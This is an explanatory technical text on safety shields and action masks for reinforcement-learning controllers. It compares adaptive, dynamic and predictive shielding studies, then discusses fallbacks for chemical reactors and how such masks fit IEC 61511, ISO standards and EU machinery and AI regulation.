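Some programs also rebuild the shield from new observations. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) placed shields on simulated traffic lights to correct the existing controller when queues became unbalanced. The program kept a weighted count of observed transitions and computed a new shield every 500 seconds. Before adding each observation, it multiplied the old counts for that state and action by a factor λ, so that older traffic patterns had less influence on the new shield.

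In one test, the traffic at a junction shifted towards a single road after 500 seconds. In another, a blocked highway sent cars through smaller streets in Helsinki, where six junctions had shields. In both, the shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller. But the shields minimise an average cost and do not guarantee that they will prevent every forbidden event.

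The method does not carry over easily to rare failures, because a λ large enough to estimate them would make the model slow to adapt to changes in the plant. The tests used a λ of 0.3, which limits the combined weight of all past observations of an action to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 observations. That suits traffic, where the latest queue is informative. Bounding a failure probability by one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, and giving weight to that many would require a λ of about 0.99997. After a change in the plant, it would then take about 21,000 new trials before they counted for half of the estimate. Pranger and colleagues suggest a separate test that detects changes and triggers an update, but they did not try it in their experiments.

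In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without any model. During training, their program arranges the recorded sequences of events in a tree and merges branches that appear to have the same future. It then computes a shield from the resulting automaton in the usual way. Merging lets the shield block an action the learner has never tried, if the action resembles one that ended badly.

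The program allows actions that the automaton has no information about, since blocking them would stop the learner from exploring. It can therefore prevent undesired behaviour only after some has occurred. In each of seven simulated tasks, including the water tank, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour. The reduction was 77% for a racing car but only 20% for a robot in a grid, from 6,996 episodes to 5,623. The robot's final controller was also less safe than one trained without a shield, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73% of test episodes compared with 80%. Waga and colleagues suspect that the merging had blocked useful exploration too.

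Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn a probabilistic automaton. They treat actions with unknown effects as harmless during training, but propose treating them as violations in the final shield. This choice matters most when the data come from a factory's production log. Experienced operators rarely cause accidents, so the log contains few examples of what to avoid. The shield therefore permits almost everything if unknown actions count as harmless, and little beyond what the operators already did if they count as violations.

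In grids where slippery squares lay beside pits, shielded learners needed about half as many episodes as unshielded ones to reach the goal in some of the larger versions. In the two largest, unshielded learners never reached it consistently within 30,000 episodes. In another type of grid, the shield made hardly any difference.

Updating the model can itself cause problems. A factory can't be restarted as easily as a training simulator, so before switching shields, the program has to find the plant's current state in the new model and check that this state is safe. If a new rule forbids positions that jobs already occupy, the old shield should stay in place, with extra restrictions, until those jobs have moved on. The controller may also need retraining. In tests by Brorholt and colleagues, rewards in several environments fell after an update and recovered only as the learner adapted.

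| Method | Before an update | During the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer | safe if the true model is a candidate | the true model stays in the set | same guarantee, at least as much freedom |
| Pranger and colleagues | best average cost under the old estimate | old shield still acts; no safety guarantee | best average cost under the new estimate |
| Waga and colleagues | blocks only what the automaton shows to be unsafe | no separate guarantee | safe once the automaton covers all the plant's behaviour |
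| Tappler and colleagues | unknown actions allowed | no separate guarantee | final shield can block unknown actions; known risks are estimates |
| Brorholt and colleagues | limits estimated risk, except during random exploration | no separate guarantee | better estimates where the learner has been |

### Is the predictive shield robust?

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) report in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that their shield is robust, without further training, when conditions differ between training and operation. Their program checks whether the controller's plan is safe for the next N steps. If the plan is unsafe, the program simulates alternatives with the shield switched on and temporarily revises the controller's action values for nearby states. The controller then chooses again, and a final check replaces any action that is still unsafe.

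The tests used two small grids. In one, four new obstacles blocked the route the robot had learnt. A simpler shield, which replaced every unsafe action with "stop", kept the robot safe but left it standing in front of the obstacle for ever. With N = 1, the predictive shield found a way round that was on average 6% longer than the shortest path, but with N = 0 the robot went round in circles. In the other grid, a gate was closed for the first few steps, and the simpler shield did slightly better because waiting was the best plan.

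In these tests, the robot's learnt route was out of date, but the shield checked each move against the obstacles actually present. Jin and colleagues assume that the safety model is correct and that a fallback controller always has a safe action. If the new obstacles had also been missing from the shield's model, the robot would have hit them. The experiments therefore support the claim that the robot still reaches its goal when conditions change, at least in small grids, but they do not show that it stays safe when the shield's model is wrong.

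Moving obstacles would also be difficult. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving one square per step could be in any of 25 squares after three steps, which is about half of the 49 squares in their larger grid.

### When no action is left

All these monitors need a *fallback*, an action or short plan that takes over after an alarm. For an AGV, stopping is usually safe. It may block an aisle, but in most warehouses that only causes delays. If a factory has already deadlocked, stopping doesn't help, and someone has to lift a job out to clear the deadlock.

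In a reactor with an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, stopping the pumps can make matters worse. The material already in the vessel continues to react, and if the cooling pump has stopped too, the temperature climbs. Suppose a full charge would heat the contents by 150 °C without cooling. If the reactor is at 80 °C and a fraction x of the charge is present but has not reacted, a cooling failure can take it to

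80 + 150x

degrees, even if the feed stops at once. If the mixture starts to decompose at 140 °C, x must stay at or below 0.4, with a margin on top. The mask has to enforce this limit on the feed long before anything fails, because afterwards no action on the feed pump can help.

The fallback might be to stop the feed and keep cooling and stirring and, if that is not enough, to empty the reactor into a tank of cold liquid. The model should then include that tank. In a Petri net, a place called "emergency tank ready" can hold a token that the "start reaction" transition removes and that returns only when the danger has passed. If two reactors share one tank, the mask lets only one of them run a dangerous step at a time.

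The program also needs a defined response to an empty mask, one that allows no actions, whether the cause is an unforeseen state, an uncertain sensor reading or a programming error. It has to detect the empty mask before the neural network selects an action.

Brorholt and colleagues permit actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best action's. Tappler and colleagues always use a relative limit, so an action passes if its chance of staying safe is at least 95% of the best action's. The mask is then never empty, but if the best action is safe only half the time, one that is safe 47.5% of the time also passes. This is reasonable in a simulator, but in a plant an empty mask should trigger the tested fallback and call an operator.

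### Can a mask count as a safety function?

A mask can in principle serve as a safety function, but the manufacturer then has to develop and test it as one, together with its sensors, computer and actuators. A correct Petri net is only part of that work. Many masks do not need this status because they prevent deadlocks and wasted steps, not injuries.

The independent shutdown system in a process plant is usually a *safety instrumented system*, with its own sensors, logic unit and valves. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016), grades them by how much they reduce risk. Level 2 systems reduce it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and level 3 systems by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

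Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously twice a year without protection and the company accepts one overflow in 1,000 years. The protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, which calls for level 3. The standard lets designers credit an ordinary control system with a factor of at most 10. If a mask earned this credit, the remaining protection would have to supply only a factor of 200, and level 2 would be enough. But if the mask runs on the same computer as the learned controller, one fault can disable both, and the designer should claim no credit for the mask.

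For driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023, sets requirements for functions such as detecting people and braking. A fleet mask that reserves aisles is a separate control layer above these functions. If the mask allows two trucks into the same aisle, their own scanners and brakes still have to prevent a collision.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A fixed mask around a learned controller falls in the second group. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, to build on it.

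The EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, without a transition period, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Under the regulation, an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This rule should not apply to a Petri net that engineers write and then leave unchanged, though the ordinary rules for safety components still may. A shield that relearns its model during operation, like the one by Waga and colleagues, would probably fall under the rule if it performed a safety function. The regulation also says that machines that continue to learn must stay within defined limits, and a fixed mask is one way to set them.

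In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, reducing the AI Act's role. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the European Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that, until 2028, machinery makers face no equivalent of AI Act duties such as those on data governance.

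Under the amended AI Act, a controller that its manufacturer describes as an optimiser can still be a "safety component" if its failure could endanger health or safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide if it failed. By the same reasoning, a learned controller that only saves energy in a furnace might also be a safety component. A hand-written mask might not be an AI system, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

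A fixed mask is easier to certify, but a mask needs to adapt when the plant changes. A designer can combine the two by placing an adaptive shield inside fixed outer limits. For the tank, the adaptive shield might move the limit for opening the valve between 85 and 91 litres as the supply pressure changes, while a separate float switch closes the inlet at 96 litres whatever the software has learnt.
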